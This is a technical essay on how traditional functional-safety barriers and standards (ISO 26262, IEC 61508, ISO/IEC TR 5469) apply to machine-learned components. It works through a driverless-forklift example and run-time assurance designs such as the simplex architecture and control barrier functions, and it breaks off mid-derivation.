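# Which traditional safety-engineering barriers survive the shift from code to learned weights

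## Safety barriers, and what changes when behaviour is learned

Safety engineering keeps machines, vehicles, aircraft and medical devices from injuring people, both when they work as intended and when something in them breaks. It relies on safety barriers, which are technical or procedural measures that stop a hazard from becoming harm or a fault from reaching service. A fence around a press is a barrier, and so is the rule that a second engineer must read a program before it goes into the press's controller. Where software runs the machine, most of the protection comes from five barriers: hazard analysis, independent safety functions, code review, verification and validation, and the safety case.

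All five barriers matured while people wrote down what a machine should do, first as requirements and then as code. Manufacturers now build machines with learned components, which are parts whose behaviour comes from training on data. Training sets a component's weights, the numbers that determine what it does. Nobody writes these weights or can read them the way an engineer reads a program. It is therefore an open question which of the five barriers still protect anyone, and what should replace those that don't.

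### Hazards, failures and integrity levels

A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm under some conditions. A forklift rolling towards a spot where someone might be standing is in a hazardous state whether or not anyone is there. Risk also takes into account how probable and how severe the harm would be.

Safety engineers start from hazards rather than failures, because a system can do harm while meeting its specification. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) illustrates this with two requirements for a self-driving car. The system requirement is that the car move into the right lane for its next turn, which it could do and still cause a crash. The safety requirement is that it not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user travelling at a legal speed to accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per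 second squared.

A safety function is meant to bring equipment to a safe state or keep it there. The safe state depends on the machine. A forklift can reach it by stopping, but an aircraft in flight cannot.

Safety functions fail in two ways. A random failure comes from hardware wear, as when a relay contact corrodes or a memory cell flips. Engineers can't predict when it will happen, but they can measure how often it does and fit a second relay in case the first fails. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or training. It recurs whenever the triggering circumstances recur, and a second copy of the same program doesn't help because it contains the same mistake. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian printing of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, recounts that the discipline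 concentrated on random hardware failures until software took over safety functions, and then turned to systematic ones.

Since nobody can put a dependable failure rate on a design mistake, industry controls systematic failure mainly through rigorous development. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. The level sets the maximum rate at which the function may fail and how rigorously its makers must build it. Machinery has a parallel scale of performance levels, from a to e, and the car standard, ISO 26262, has a scale from A to D. Under ISO 26262, engineers assign a level to a hazard, and that level passes to the safety goal that addresses the hazard and to every requirement derived from that goal.

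IEC 61508 is still in its second edition. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page lists early 2027 as the expected date for the third. The third edition's draft scope, posted by BSI, the British standards body, includes some classes of AI software, one of them only in combination with a separate AI specification.

### The five barriers and the V-model

The barriers work at different moments in a machine's life.

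- Hazard analysis comes early. Engineers list the hazardous states the machine could get into, estimate the risk of each and decide what must prevent it. Everything downstream inherits the list, gaps included.
- An independent safety function is a separate and usually much simpler device that detects a dangerous state and forces the machine into a safe one, whatever the main controller is doing. It is worth having only if it does not fail together with the controller.
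- In code review, engineers other than the author read the program, looking for mistakes and for behaviour that no requirement calls for. This works because the program's logic is there on the page.
- Verification checks that a system meets its specification. Validation checks that it does what people need in its real use, which the specification may have got wrong.
- A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An independent assessor can attack it step by step.

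Most safety standards arrange this work along a V. Engineers start with requirements at the top left and refine them into an architecture, then designs for single units, and finally code at the bottom. They then work up the right arm, testing single units, units joined together, and the whole system, and checking each against the description at the same level on the left.

Suppose a truck is required to stop before it touches a person. Engineers might turn this into a more detailed requirement, such as "the brake controller applies full braking within a tenth of a second of a stop signal", then implement it as a particular function in the code and test it with a stopwatch. They keep the links between these items, a practice called traceability. *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) defines traceability as the ability to relate any identifiable item of the engineering work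 to any other and to maintain those links over time. The safety case depends on the same links, since it has to connect each hazardous behaviour to the requirements that mitigate it.

The left arm of the V assumes that someone has fully specified each component's behaviour, so that engineers can check every refinement against the level above it. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) make this point in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, crediting earlier work by Spanfelner and colleagues.

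### Where weights come from

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. A camera image enters as a list of pixel brightnesses, x. Each layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function, f, such as replacing negative results with zero. The first layer computes h = f(Wx + b), where W and b hold the layer's weights. The result, h, is the input to the next layer. In a person detector, the last layer might produce a single number p between 0 and 1, which the designers treat as the probability that the image contains a person.

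The weights start out random, so at first p is worthless. To improve it, engineers collect images and have people label them. A loss function then converts each error into a number. For an image that does contain a person a common choice is −ln p, which is about 1.20 when p is 0.3 and about 0.11 when p is 0.9. Calculus gives the slope of the average loss L with respect to every single weight w, and the training program moves each weight a small step downhill:

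w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the size of the step. The program repeats this over batch after batch of images, adjusting what may be millions of weights each time, until the error on images held back from training stops falling. (Machine-learning engineers call that last check "validation", which has caused some confusion, since it is not what a safety engineer means by the word.)

People write much of a neural network system by hand, including the layout of the layers, the loss function, the training program, and the software that runs the finished network on a chip. The Bureau of Indian Standards text treats these parts much like any other software, which existing methods can often handle. The weights are the difficult part because they hold the knowledge about the application and, in complex networks, are too intricate for anyone to understand and verify.

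Ordinary software has a milder version of the same problem. In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines by sending out a faulty configuration file, although its program code had run without trouble for months. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) uses this case to argue that data matters as much as code and that developers validate it less often. In a learned component, nearly all of the behaviour that matters is in the data file.

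### Four differences from code

A learned component has no complete specification. Salay and colleagues ask, "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" Rules cover part of it. They suggest, for example, that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, which would filter out some false alarms. But no list of rules separates every person from every object that looks like one, which is why developers use training. The training set stands in for the missing specification, and it is always incomplete. Dangerous situations matter most, but they are rare, so the training set tends to have the fewest examples of them.

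Specifications for ordinary software are incomplete too. Shaw argues that much of what users need is tacit and that no requirement captures it, so the difference between code and learned behaviour is partly one of degree. But an engineer can at least check code against the written requirement, even if that requirement misses some of what users need, whereas for "detect people" there is very little written down to check against.

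A trained network also lacks readable logic. When conventional software behaves oddly, an engineer can trace through the code to find out how and why. In a large neural network, a single weight contributes to the response to almost any image and has no specific meaning. Some trained models are easier to interpret. Salay and colleagues contrast neural networks with a Bayesian network for weather prediction, whose parts have names like "precipitation type". But the models that do best on camera images are mostly opaque.

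The residual error rate is perhaps the hardest of the four for a safety engineer to accept. A programmer who fixes a bug expects it to stay fixed, but developers release a person detector knowing that it gets some fraction of images wrong. They can estimate that fraction, but Salay and colleagues note that the estimate carries only a statistical guarantee and that the rate in service may differ. Shaw describes results of this type as "probably approximately correct", a phrase from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant.

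These errors fit badly into the old division between random and systematic failure. A trained network normally gives the same answer to the same image, and every truck in a fleet with the same weights will make the same mistake. Its failures are therefore systematic by definition. Yet engineers can usually describe them only by a rate, as they do for random failures such as worn relays. The field has not settled whether a measured rate is an acceptable way to describe a design flaw.

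Finally, retraining can change behaviour everywhere. Programmers divide code into modules so that a change in one place has limited effects elsewhere, and those effects can be found. Training does not confine changes in this way. Even the same data can produce a different network, and slightly different data can change the internal structure arbitrarily. The Bureau of Indian Standards text describes how images that engineers add to reduce one risk can disturb what the network had learned about another. A retrained network may well behave almost exactly like its predecessor, or better, but nobody can tell by comparing the two sets of weights, so old test results do not automatically apply to the new network.

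### A driverless forklift

A hypothetical driverless forklift, built from real components, moves pallets through a warehouse where people also walk. A learned camera system detects people and sets the forklift's speed, fast in an empty aisle and slow when someone is nearby. A safety-rated laser scanner near the floor stops the forklift if anything comes too close.

The scanner measures distances across a flat plane by timing the return of light pulses, and engineers define zones in that plane. In the typical arrangement described in *Safety laser scanners boost AGV productivity and safety*, an object in the outer zone may set off an alarm, one in the middle zone may slow the vehicle, and one in the innermost zone, the protective field, stops it. By default, the scanner must detect the object on two successive sweeps. According to the scanner maker SICK's *The perfect size of the protective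 field on an industrial autonomous vehicle* (2021), a safety function that includes such a device can reach at most performance level d or SIL 2.

The camera is there because the scanner cannot identify what it detects. The forklift manufacturer KION Group's *Is it a human or a shelf?* (2019) reports that self-driving trucks brake for a fluttering plastic tarpaulin just as they do for a human being. KION's engineers tried to fix this with deep learning, and began by manually driving a sensor platform through warehouses to collect training images. *PROTECT*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes a similar prototype for robot arms. A learned camera system slows or stops the arm depending on how near a person is, but lets it keep running when only a vehicle approaches. Conventional motion detection without AI adds a second layer.

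A stopping-distance calculation shows how the two systems interact. A truck travels some distance while its electronics respond, and more while it brakes. If the total response time is 0.3 seconds and the deceleration is one metre per second squared, a truck moving at two metres per second needs 0.6 + 2.0 = 2.6 metres to stop. At one metre per second, it needs 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 metres.

Now someone steps out from between the racks, 1.5 metres ahead. The scanner triggers at once in both cases, but only the slow truck stops in time. According to TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), the standard for driverless trucks requires a truck to stop before its rigid parts touch a stationary person, and both person detection and brake control must reach performance level d. It does not cover people who step sideways into the path. The outcome therefore depends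 on the speed the camera system set a few seconds earlier, even if the paperwork lists the camera as a convenience and the scanner as the safety function.

The five barriers fare differently on this truck. Hazard analysis is easy to start, because an annex to the truck standard (ISO, 2023) lists the significant hazards, and the truck hitting a person is an obvious one. The next step, listing the circumstances in which the camera system misses someone, is less certain. KION's engineers mention dark corners and a shifted camera. Fraunhofer IKS's *Dependable Person Detection* adds people who are partly hidden or in unusual postures. These examples come from experience, and no analysis of the weights will show that the list is complete.

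The scanner, as the independent safety function, seems to survive best of the five barriers, because it works the same way however good the camera's weights are and however recently they changed. Its reach remains doubtful, as the person between the racks shows, and a single cause, such as thick dust, might disable both camera and scanner. Conventional barriers also have systematic failures. *Using laser scanners* (2015), from the research institute of the German accident insurers (DGUV), reports that users often ignored the manufacturer's instructions on extra safety distance and so drew detection zones of the wrong size.

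Code reviewers can read the brake controller, the scanner settings and the software that runs the network, but they can't work out what the network will do by reading its several million weights. They could review the training program and a sample of the labelled images instead, though it is far from obvious that this would catch the same mistakes.

Testing the brakes is routine. The test team loads the truck, drives it at a dummy and measures the gap. Testing the camera system yields a score, say 995 people detected out of 1,000, that applies only to the thousand images tested. The team has no specification it can use to identify which images it left out, and after each retraining it has to decide how much of the testing to repeat.

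The safety case combines all this into an argument that the truck will not injure people because the camera slows it, the scanner stops it and the brakes hold. Design documents, reviewed code and tests against written requirements support the claim about the brakes, while the claim about the camera rests on an error rate from a sample. An assessor has to decide whether that error rate is enough evidence for the camera's part of the argument.

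Engineers and researchers give four different answers to what should carry the burden of proof for a component like this camera:

- Keep the learned part outside the safety function, so that simpler conventional equipment carries the proof, much as Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, propose for self-driving cars.
- Extend the development process to data and training, with planned checks at every step that do for learning what software assurance does for code.
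- Judge the component by measured performance, and accept it once enough driving, testing or service shows that it fails rarely enough.
- Examine the trained model itself, and find out which internal features and computations produce its outputs.

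## What audits of existing safety standards found

Safety standards give much of the barriers' detail in long tables that list techniques and grade how strongly each applies at each integrity level. Two groups have gone through such tables row by row to find out which techniques still work on a learned component. One examined the car standard, ISO 26262, in 2017, and the other examined the general industrial standard, IEC 61508, for a technical report published in 2024.

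### ISO 26262, audited in 2017

Salay and colleagues worked from the 2011 first edition of ISO 26262. Part 6 covers software and lists 75 techniques. It rates each technique as highly recommended, recommended, or neither at each level from A to D. For error handling at level C, the only highly recommended mechanism is graceful degradation, which means continuing with reduced functions after a fault. At level D, an independent channel running in parallel is also highly recommended.

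The audit depended on how much of a car's software might be learned. Salay and colleagues assumed that people program the architecture and that learning happens only inside individual units. They advised against using a single network to go straight from camera images to steering commands, with no separate lane detection or path planning, because ISO 26262 assumes a stable hierarchy of parts, and retraining can rearrange whatever structure a network has. Of the 75 techniques, 34 are meant for units. They sorted these 34 by whether engineers can use them unchanged on learned units, need to adapt them, or can't apply them.

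About 40 per cent of the unit-level techniques, or roughly 14 of the 34, did not apply at all, regardless of how strongly the standard recommends them. Engineers could use the other 60 per cent or so, either as they stand or with adaptation.

Most of the techniques that passed unchanged are black-box techniques, which look only at inputs and outputs. In boundary value testing, for example, an engineer picks inputs at the edges of the permitted range and checks the outputs, which works the same way for code and weights. The techniques that failed deal with the text of the code. One rule forbids using the same variable name for two purposes, but a network has no variable names to reuse. Walk-throughs, in which colleagues go through a program's logic together, partly carried over. Their purpose still makes sense, but nobody can follow the logic of the weights, so reviewers would need something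 else to examine. Fault injection also survived, even though it looks inside the component, because engineers can break links in a network or randomly change its weights.

The 60 per cent figure offers limited reassurance. Highly recommended techniques did fairly well, but mostly those for the lower integrity levels, where less depends on the software. The audit also counts a technique as applicable if an engineer can carry it out, regardless of how much the result is worth. For example, if a program slows a truck whenever an obstacle is nearer than two metres, tests at 1.99 and 2.01 metres are informative about all other distances, because the code treats every value on the same side of the threshold alike. A person detector has no such written threshold, so correct results on two images are little evidence that it will be right about a third.

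Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 state the purpose of each technique without prescribing how to achieve it. For example, the standard could replace its rule on variable names with a requirement to use "accepted clarity increasing" techniques, whatever those turn out to be for a neural network.

The audit describes a standard that did not cover machine learning, a gap that later publications have narrowed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm caused by a system's performance limits rather than its faults, and has an annex on machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800 followed with guidance on AI in road vehicles.

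### IEC 61508, audited in 2024

The other audit is Annex A of ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards reprinted. It comments on nearly every row of the technique tables in IEC 61508's software part, Part 3. Ten of the rows show the range of verdicts.

| Technique in IEC 61508-3 | Verdict for AI elements | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing system safety requirements forward to software requirements | Applies to general-purpose parts | For a model, the requirement can be hard to define: "all pedestrians" includes a person in a wheelchair |
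| Fault detection | Several methods exist | One is to check whether inputs have shifted |
| Diverse monitor | Possible | The monitor may be conventional software or a differently trained model |
| Stateless design | Not appropriate | No reason given |
| Certified tools | Difficult | Developers mostly train models with off-the-shelf software |
| Coding standards | Apply to libraries | Very difficult for models |
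| Module size limits | Apply in altered form | Count network nodes, connections or layers, not lines of code |
| Probabilistic testing | Applies | Needs a target probability and a systematically specified test set |
| Formal proof | Possible to some extent | Hardly possible for a whole application |
| Impact analysis after a change | Applies | Should also consider the operating context and plan for model changes |

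The verdict on stateless design is puzzling, because a simple image network is stateless, meaning it keeps no memory from one input to the next.

By far the most common verdict in the annex is that a technique is "applicable to AI technology elements as well". But a note at the start limits the annex to elements that developers can already build and review under existing standards, so the verdict is close to true by definition.

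The more useful verdicts distinguish elements that depend on the application from those that don't. A library that multiplies matrices does the same job whether the network is looking for people or for tumours, and engineers can hold it to a coding standard like any other program. The trained model does depend on the application, and the annex gives a pessimistic assessment of any technique that involves reading its code or proving things about it. According to the annex, structural coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests have exercised, works on the code that describes the network but is less informative there than for ordinary code.

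The two audits roughly agree, although they looked at different standards seven years apart. The annex also partly meets the request made by Salay and colleagues. The row on module size keeps the old rule's purpose, which is to stop units from becoming too complex to assess, but changes what engineers count.

The annex probably accepts traceability too readily. It accepts without comment the links from software requirements to architecture and design, and from design to tests. But these links all depend on the top-level requirement, which the annex says may be difficult to write for a model. It offers a solution in some cases, because existing standards for protective sensors define person detection in measurable terms, such as a certain number of pixels or samples that must return a value within a stated tolerance, whatever software produces them. That approach suits a component that measures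 distance better than one that has to decide whether a shape is a person.

### Technology classes and usage levels

TR 5469 also includes a scheme for deciding how to treat an AI element, based on whether methods exist for assuring the technology and what it does in the system.

Technology falls into one of three classes, depending on whether developers have methods to make it safe. Developers can build and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. For Class II, existing standards achieve only part of what safety requires, but developers can identify additional methods to cover the rest. For Class III, no such methods are known. Different elements of one product can fall into different classes. For example, the C++ libraries underneath a neural network are Class I, while the deep learning model is more likely to be Class II or III.

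The answer to the question about use is a level:

- A1: the AI is part of a safety-relevant system and can make automated decisions there.
- A2: the AI is part of such a system but cannot make automated decisions, as with some diagnostic functions.
- B1: engineers use the AI only to develop the system, and the function they develop with it can make automated decisions.
- B2: engineers use the AI only during development, and no automated decision-making is possible.
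- C: the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
- D: the AI is outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because something such as a software sandbox separates the two.

Existing standards suffice for Class I at every level. For Class II, developers need to assemble a separate set of requirements for each level from A1 to C, using existing standards and the additional methods. For Class III, the ISO and IEC experts knew of no sufficient set of methods at any level from A1 to C at publication in January 2024. Moving a Class III component out of the safety function therefore doesn't help much if the component can still influence that function. Existing standards suffice for all three classes only at level D, which is also the only level that permits a component to keep learning in service.

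Safety specialists at the German accident insurers' research institute criticised the draft scheme in KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* (KAN is a German body that represents occupational safety in standards work). They pointed out that the usage levels ignore how dangerous the whole machine is, so a toy and a steel press could get the same level. They also objected that the classes depend only on compliance with safety standards, not on features of the technology. Since those standards had failed to address AI, compliance with them seemed an odd way to classify it. Both criticisms still apply to the published version. A component's class reflects the state of engineering knowledge, so it can change even if the component does not.

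### The forklift's camera in two roles

In the warehouse example, the learned camera system sets the forklift's speed and a laser scanner stops it. The camera system seems to belong at level C. TR 5469's example for that level is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand on a safety system, and the scanner will have to stop the truck less often if the truck slows down near people.

Level C is meant to include AI that clearly adds protection and whose failure is not critical to keeping risk acceptable. But the person who steps out from between the racks is safe only if the camera has already slowed the truck. If the manufacturer's risk assessment depends on that lower speed, a camera failure is critical and level A1 looks like the right classification. Level D does not apply, because the camera is there to change the truck's speed at the moment the scanner has to act.

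The manufacturer could instead remove the scanner and have the camera system trigger the stop. TR 5469 works through almost exactly this case. Cameras around a driverless warehouse truck feed a neural network, which estimates the distance to whatever is in each part of the image. Conventional software turns these distances into a three-dimensional view, checks whether anything is too close, and if so sends a stop signal to the motor. The network is at level A1 because its output leads to an automated safety decision, and the example places it in Class II.

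The case for Class II is thin. It starts from six properties the network should have, including robustness to disturbed inputs and tolerance of a warehouse that differs from the training data. It analyses only one of them in detail, verifiability, and only for the last stage, when the trained network produces its outputs. The criteria there are items such as "test plans", "independently reviewed results" and "predetermined stopping criteria". None of them includes figures, so a manufacturer whose truck must reach performance level d would have good questions to ask but no threshold to meet. Class II means that relevant methods exist, and the manufacturer and the assessor must decide whether they are good enough for this truck.

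### Adaptive flight control

In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) argues that TR 5469 describes AI too narrowly, using flight control as the counterexample. TR 5469 contains no binding requirements, but Ladkin observes that the narrowness still matters because courts and other outsiders treat such documents as a guide to how the profession thinks things should be done.

The wording Ladkin quotes divides an AI system into a "model", which holds knowledge about the application, and an "algorithm", which queries the model to produce a result such as a prediction. The algorithm resembles a software library and contains little knowledge of what the application is for, so engineers can often check it by existing methods. The Indian printing makes much the same division, but calls the general part the "model" and the learned part its "parameters".

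In the early 2000s NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter, the NF-15B, with a neural network in its control system. The network was meant to let the pilot fly with normal control inputs after the aircraft lost some of its control surfaces, for example through battle damage, and to improve certain manoeuvres beyond what a pilot could achieve with standard controls. In this kind of adaptive control, the network receives the same sensor readings as the conventional control program, and its output modifies the commands to the actuators that move the aircraft. The movement changes the sensor readings, and the cycle repeats.

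Ladkin finds nothing in this loop that matches the neutral, library-like algorithm. The adaptive controller contains the network, embodies the goals of the application and directly affects safety, since a wrong command changes the aircraft's flight. Its output is a command rather than a prediction, a difference Ladkin calls irreconcilable.

That last point is weaker than it sounds, because prediction was only an example of an output, as Ladkin acknowledges, and a controller network is still a general formula with learned parameters under the Indian printing's wording. The feedback loop is harder to accommodate, because each command helps determine the next input and errors can compound. TR 5469 includes a note that its diagram of an AI system omits such loops.

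The scheme of levels also has no place for adaptive flight controllers that keep learning during flight. It permits such learning only at level D, where the AI cannot affect safety, and a network that helps to steer an aircraft could hardly qualify. NASA flew such controllers two decades before the table of levels appeared, but those flights don't show that the table is too strict, because they were experiments with a pilot on board, over mostly empty desert in the Mojave. Ladkin's own condition is also demanding, since it says an adaptive controller should be accurate on all inputs in its operational envelope.

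### Artificial intelligence in IEC 61508 itself

The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, has a row in its software tables that is neutral about AI at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" at every higher level, according to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by an engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices. This row is the source of the claim, sometimes made by engineers, that the standard rules out AI above SIL 1.

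The IEC 61508 row that marks AI as "not recommended" has the full title "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", so it covers AI used to correct faults, not a camera that detects people. "Not recommended" is also weaker than a ban. Lundteigen explains in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a university course text, that the phrase advises strongly against a technique and that engineers who use it anyway should justify doing so. Analog Devices quotes a more encouraging passage from Part 7 of the same edition, which says that AI can support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way" in diverse channels of a system. The German specialists writing for KAN concluded that the standard had no usable information on AI in functional safety, which seems fair given that this material amounts to one row and one sentence.

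The third edition will be more explicit. The draft scope of Part 1 that BSI posted uses the classes from TR 5469. Under that draft, Part 1 applies by itself to Class I software, but applies to Class II software only together with ISO/IEC TS 22440, the separate AI specification. The final vote on Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, as did voting on Part 3. IEC (2026) lists a clarification about artificial intelligence among the main changes to Part 1, and new requirements on regression testing for Part 3. Regression testing means repeating earlier tests after a change, and any team that retrains a network will need to do a good deal of it.

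Class III remains outside the draft scope. A note permits engineers to apply safety integrity levels (SILs) to the hardware that runs a Class III model, but the scope includes no way to apply them to the model itself.

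## The case for keeping the learned part outside the safety function

One response to the lack of an integrity level for Class III models is to design the machine so that the model doesn't need one. Engineers use conventional methods to build and check a separate function that can always prevent harm, so the learned component may do anything useful.

Engineers were separating protection from control long before machine learning. In a nuclear plant, a control system adjusts the reactor to produce the required power, while a protection system shuts it down if a reading such as pressure or temperature passes a set limit. US regulations require enough separation that the protection system still works after a failure in the control system. The protection system can be simple because it only has to shut the reactor down. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum recommend the split for that reason in *Separating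 Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*.

The argument is stronger for learned components. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), a set of slides from the aerospace company Collins, describes assurance as showing that a system works and that it holds no surprises. Nobody knows how to show that a network with millions of weights holds no surprises, but this is unnecessary if a conventional function catches every dangerous one.

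Engineers call this approach run-time assurance when the separate function monitors the machine in operation and overrides unsafe commands. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that a more complex main controller does not make the safety proof harder, and that engineers need not repeat the proof when they change that controller. This is a large advantage for a network that can behave differently after every retraining.

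### The simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation from Sha's group, summarises it as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts correctly, and also have a fast one that they cannot verify. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list, but not add, delete or alter any. A short verified routine then checks in one pass that the result is in order. If the check fails, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The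 output is always correct, even if the fast program is faulty.

A forklift is harder to protect, because there is no quick test of whether a steering or speed command is correct. Sha's solution is to test something easier, namely whether the simple controller could still rescue the machine after the command. The set of states from which it could is the recoverable region. A simplex system repeats the same cycle many times a second:

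1. The complex controller, which may be a neural network, reads the sensors and issues a command.
2. A trusted switch calculates the state the machine would reach by carrying out that command.
3. If that state lies inside the recoverable region, the switch passes the command on.
4. If it lies outside, the switch blocks the command and connects the simple verified controller, which keeps the machine in the region or brings it to rest.

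The safety argument is by induction. The machine starts inside the region. The switch lets through only commands that leave it inside, and whenever the switch blocks one, the simple controller can keep the machine inside. The machine therefore never leaves, regardless of how the complex controller works.

The complex controller can be a person. Sha's example is a hospital pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient, but the pump must be safe whatever the patient does. Sha also cites the Boeing 777, whose normal flight control software is new and elaborate. Its secondary controller uses the 747's control laws, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of flight that the older laws can handle.

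Engineers still have to verify the three properties Sha lists. Faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the switch or the simple controller, both must run on time, and the simple controller must work despite every fault the designers assumed possible. The first property is easy to lose if the network and the switch share a processor.

The learned component's reliability still matters when there is a backup. Hobbs and colleagues say that run-time assurance does not replace having some confidence in the main controller. Suppose the backup fails once in every thousand times it is needed. If the learned controller needs it once a year, the backup will fail about once in a thousand years, but if the controller needs it ten times a day, the backup will fail three or four times a year.

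### When the forklift has to brake

For the warehouse forklift, the simple controller only has to apply the brakes, so the recoverable region depends on stopping distance. Let v be the truck's speed, t the delay between a stop command and the brakes taking hold, and a the deceleration. During the delay, the truck covers vt. Braking then takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a). The total is:

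d = vt + v²/(2a)

For the forklift at 2 metres per second, with its delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 1 metre per second squared, d is again 2.6 metres. For a car at 15 metres per second, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, d is 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres. The car brakes six times as hard but needs ten times the distance, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

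The recoverable region contains every combination of speed and gap in which the gap is at least d. It is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall. The car hasn't hit the wall yet, but no controller can stop it in time.

Braking only once the gap falls below d is slightly too late, because the truck keeps moving between checks. Suppose the switch checks the gap ten times a second, d is 2.6 metres, and the truck is moving at 2 metres per second towards a person 2.65 metres away. The gap exceeds d, so the switch does nothing. At the next check the gap is 2.45 metres. The switch now triggers the brakes, but the truck needs 2.6 metres to stop and would go 15 centimetres too far.

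The switch must therefore test the state that the truck would be in one step later. If the complex controller requests an acceleration u for a step of length T, the new speed is v′ = v + uT and the new gap is g′ = g − vT − ½uT². The switch passes the command only if:

g′ ≥ v′t + v′²/(2a)

At a steady 2 metres per second, this raises the threshold from 2.6 to 2.8 metres. The difference is greater when the truck is speeding up. At 1.5 metres per second, the truck needs 1.575 metres to stop, but if the network requests an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the switch must block the request unless the gap is at least 1.915 metres.

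### NASA's formal proof

At NASA's Langley Research Center, Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, proved the simplex argument in PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Their model combines software steps with continuous motion and leaves the untrusted controller undefined. To show that a particular drone is safe, an engineer has to establish three things:

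- The drone starts in a safe state.
- While the untrusted controller is in charge, the drone stays safe, and if the monitor's condition fails, the drone is still in a state that the trusted controller can take over.
- From any such state, the trusted controller keeps the drone safe for as long as it runs.

The proof allows for a monitor that takes a reading only every τ seconds. In one worked example, a drone must stay more than a distance D behind another. Both drones keep their speeds within the same range, which has width ΔV, and the follower can brake at A. In the worst case, the follower closes the gap at ΔV for a full sampling interval before it begins to brake. By the same reasoning as for the forklift, the monitor should require a gap of more than D + ΔVτ + ΔV²/(2A).

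The condition printed in the paper instead works out to D + ΔV²/(2A) − Aτ²/2. That would make the required gap shorter when the monitor checks less often, which can't be right. It is probably a misprint, since the machine-checked version is in a separate library. Still, a formal proof covers only the formula in the proof file, and someone has to copy that same formula into the aircraft.

The proofs also rely on assumptions about the untrusted controller, so it isn't entirely a black box. In the follower example, Slagel and colleagues assume that both drones stay within their speed limits, and in another example they assume a maximum speed in each direction. A learned controller won't inherently respect such limits, so some other trusted part has to enforce them. The proofs depend on the model of motion too. If a wet floor halves the forklift's braking, its stopping distance from 2 metres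 per second rises from 2.6 to 4.6 metres, and a switch that still uses the dry-floor figure will trigger 2 metres too late.

### A standard, and two relaxations

ASTM International published the first standard for run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft in 2017 and revised it in 2021 as F3269-21. Its blocks correspond closely to Sha's. The complex function is the part that engineers cannot assure by conventional means. An input manager supplies the assured parts with reliable data. A safety monitor compares the aircraft's state with set limits, a switch selects which function's commands go through, and one or more recovery functions take over when needed.

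Having several recovery functions creates a new problem when two dangers arise at once. Hobbs and colleagues describe an experimental network of separate monitors that handles the most critical danger first, as a human pilot would. An aircraft about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace would climb first, and might cross the boundary as it climbed. A single integrated system could choose a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

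Sha's design puts most of the verification effort into the simple controller. Black-box simplex, a later design, doesn't require that controller to be verified. In each cycle, the unverified backup controller calculates a complete path from the next state to somewhere safe. A trusted checker simulates the path, and if it is safe, the system stores it and lets the main controller's command through. If the backup fails to find a safe path, the machine follows the last one that passed. Engineers must instead verify the checker and the simulation, which must predict the machine's motion accurately several seconds ahead.

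Neural simplex is less strict with the complex controller, which is a neural network. After a rescue, the network can regain control once the machine is well inside the recoverable region, and the system retrains it on the episode so that it will need fewer rescues. The simple controller must still be verified. Letting a network learn in service would conflict with most of TR 5469's usage levels, but here the switch limits what newly learned behaviour can do.

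### Correcting a command

A simplex switch has only two settings, so near the edge of the recoverable region it may flip back and forth between the network and full braking. This wears out the brakes and may throw the load off the forks. A safety filter avoids this by changing the network's command as little as possible. F3269-21 also allows for such designs.

The filter needs a function h that is positive inside the recoverable region, zero on its edge and negative outside. For the forklift, leaving out the reaction delay to keep the algebra short, a suitable function is the spare distance:

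h = g − v²/(2a)

The filter limits how fast h may fall. This is the control barrier condition:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive number that the designer chooses. Far from the edge, h is large and may fall quickly. At the edge h is zero, so it may not fall at all, and the truck cannot cross. Since the gap shrinks at speed v and the speed changes at the commanded acceleration u, dh/dt equals −v − vu/a. Substituting this into the condition and solving for u gives the largest acceleration that the filter will pass:

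u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

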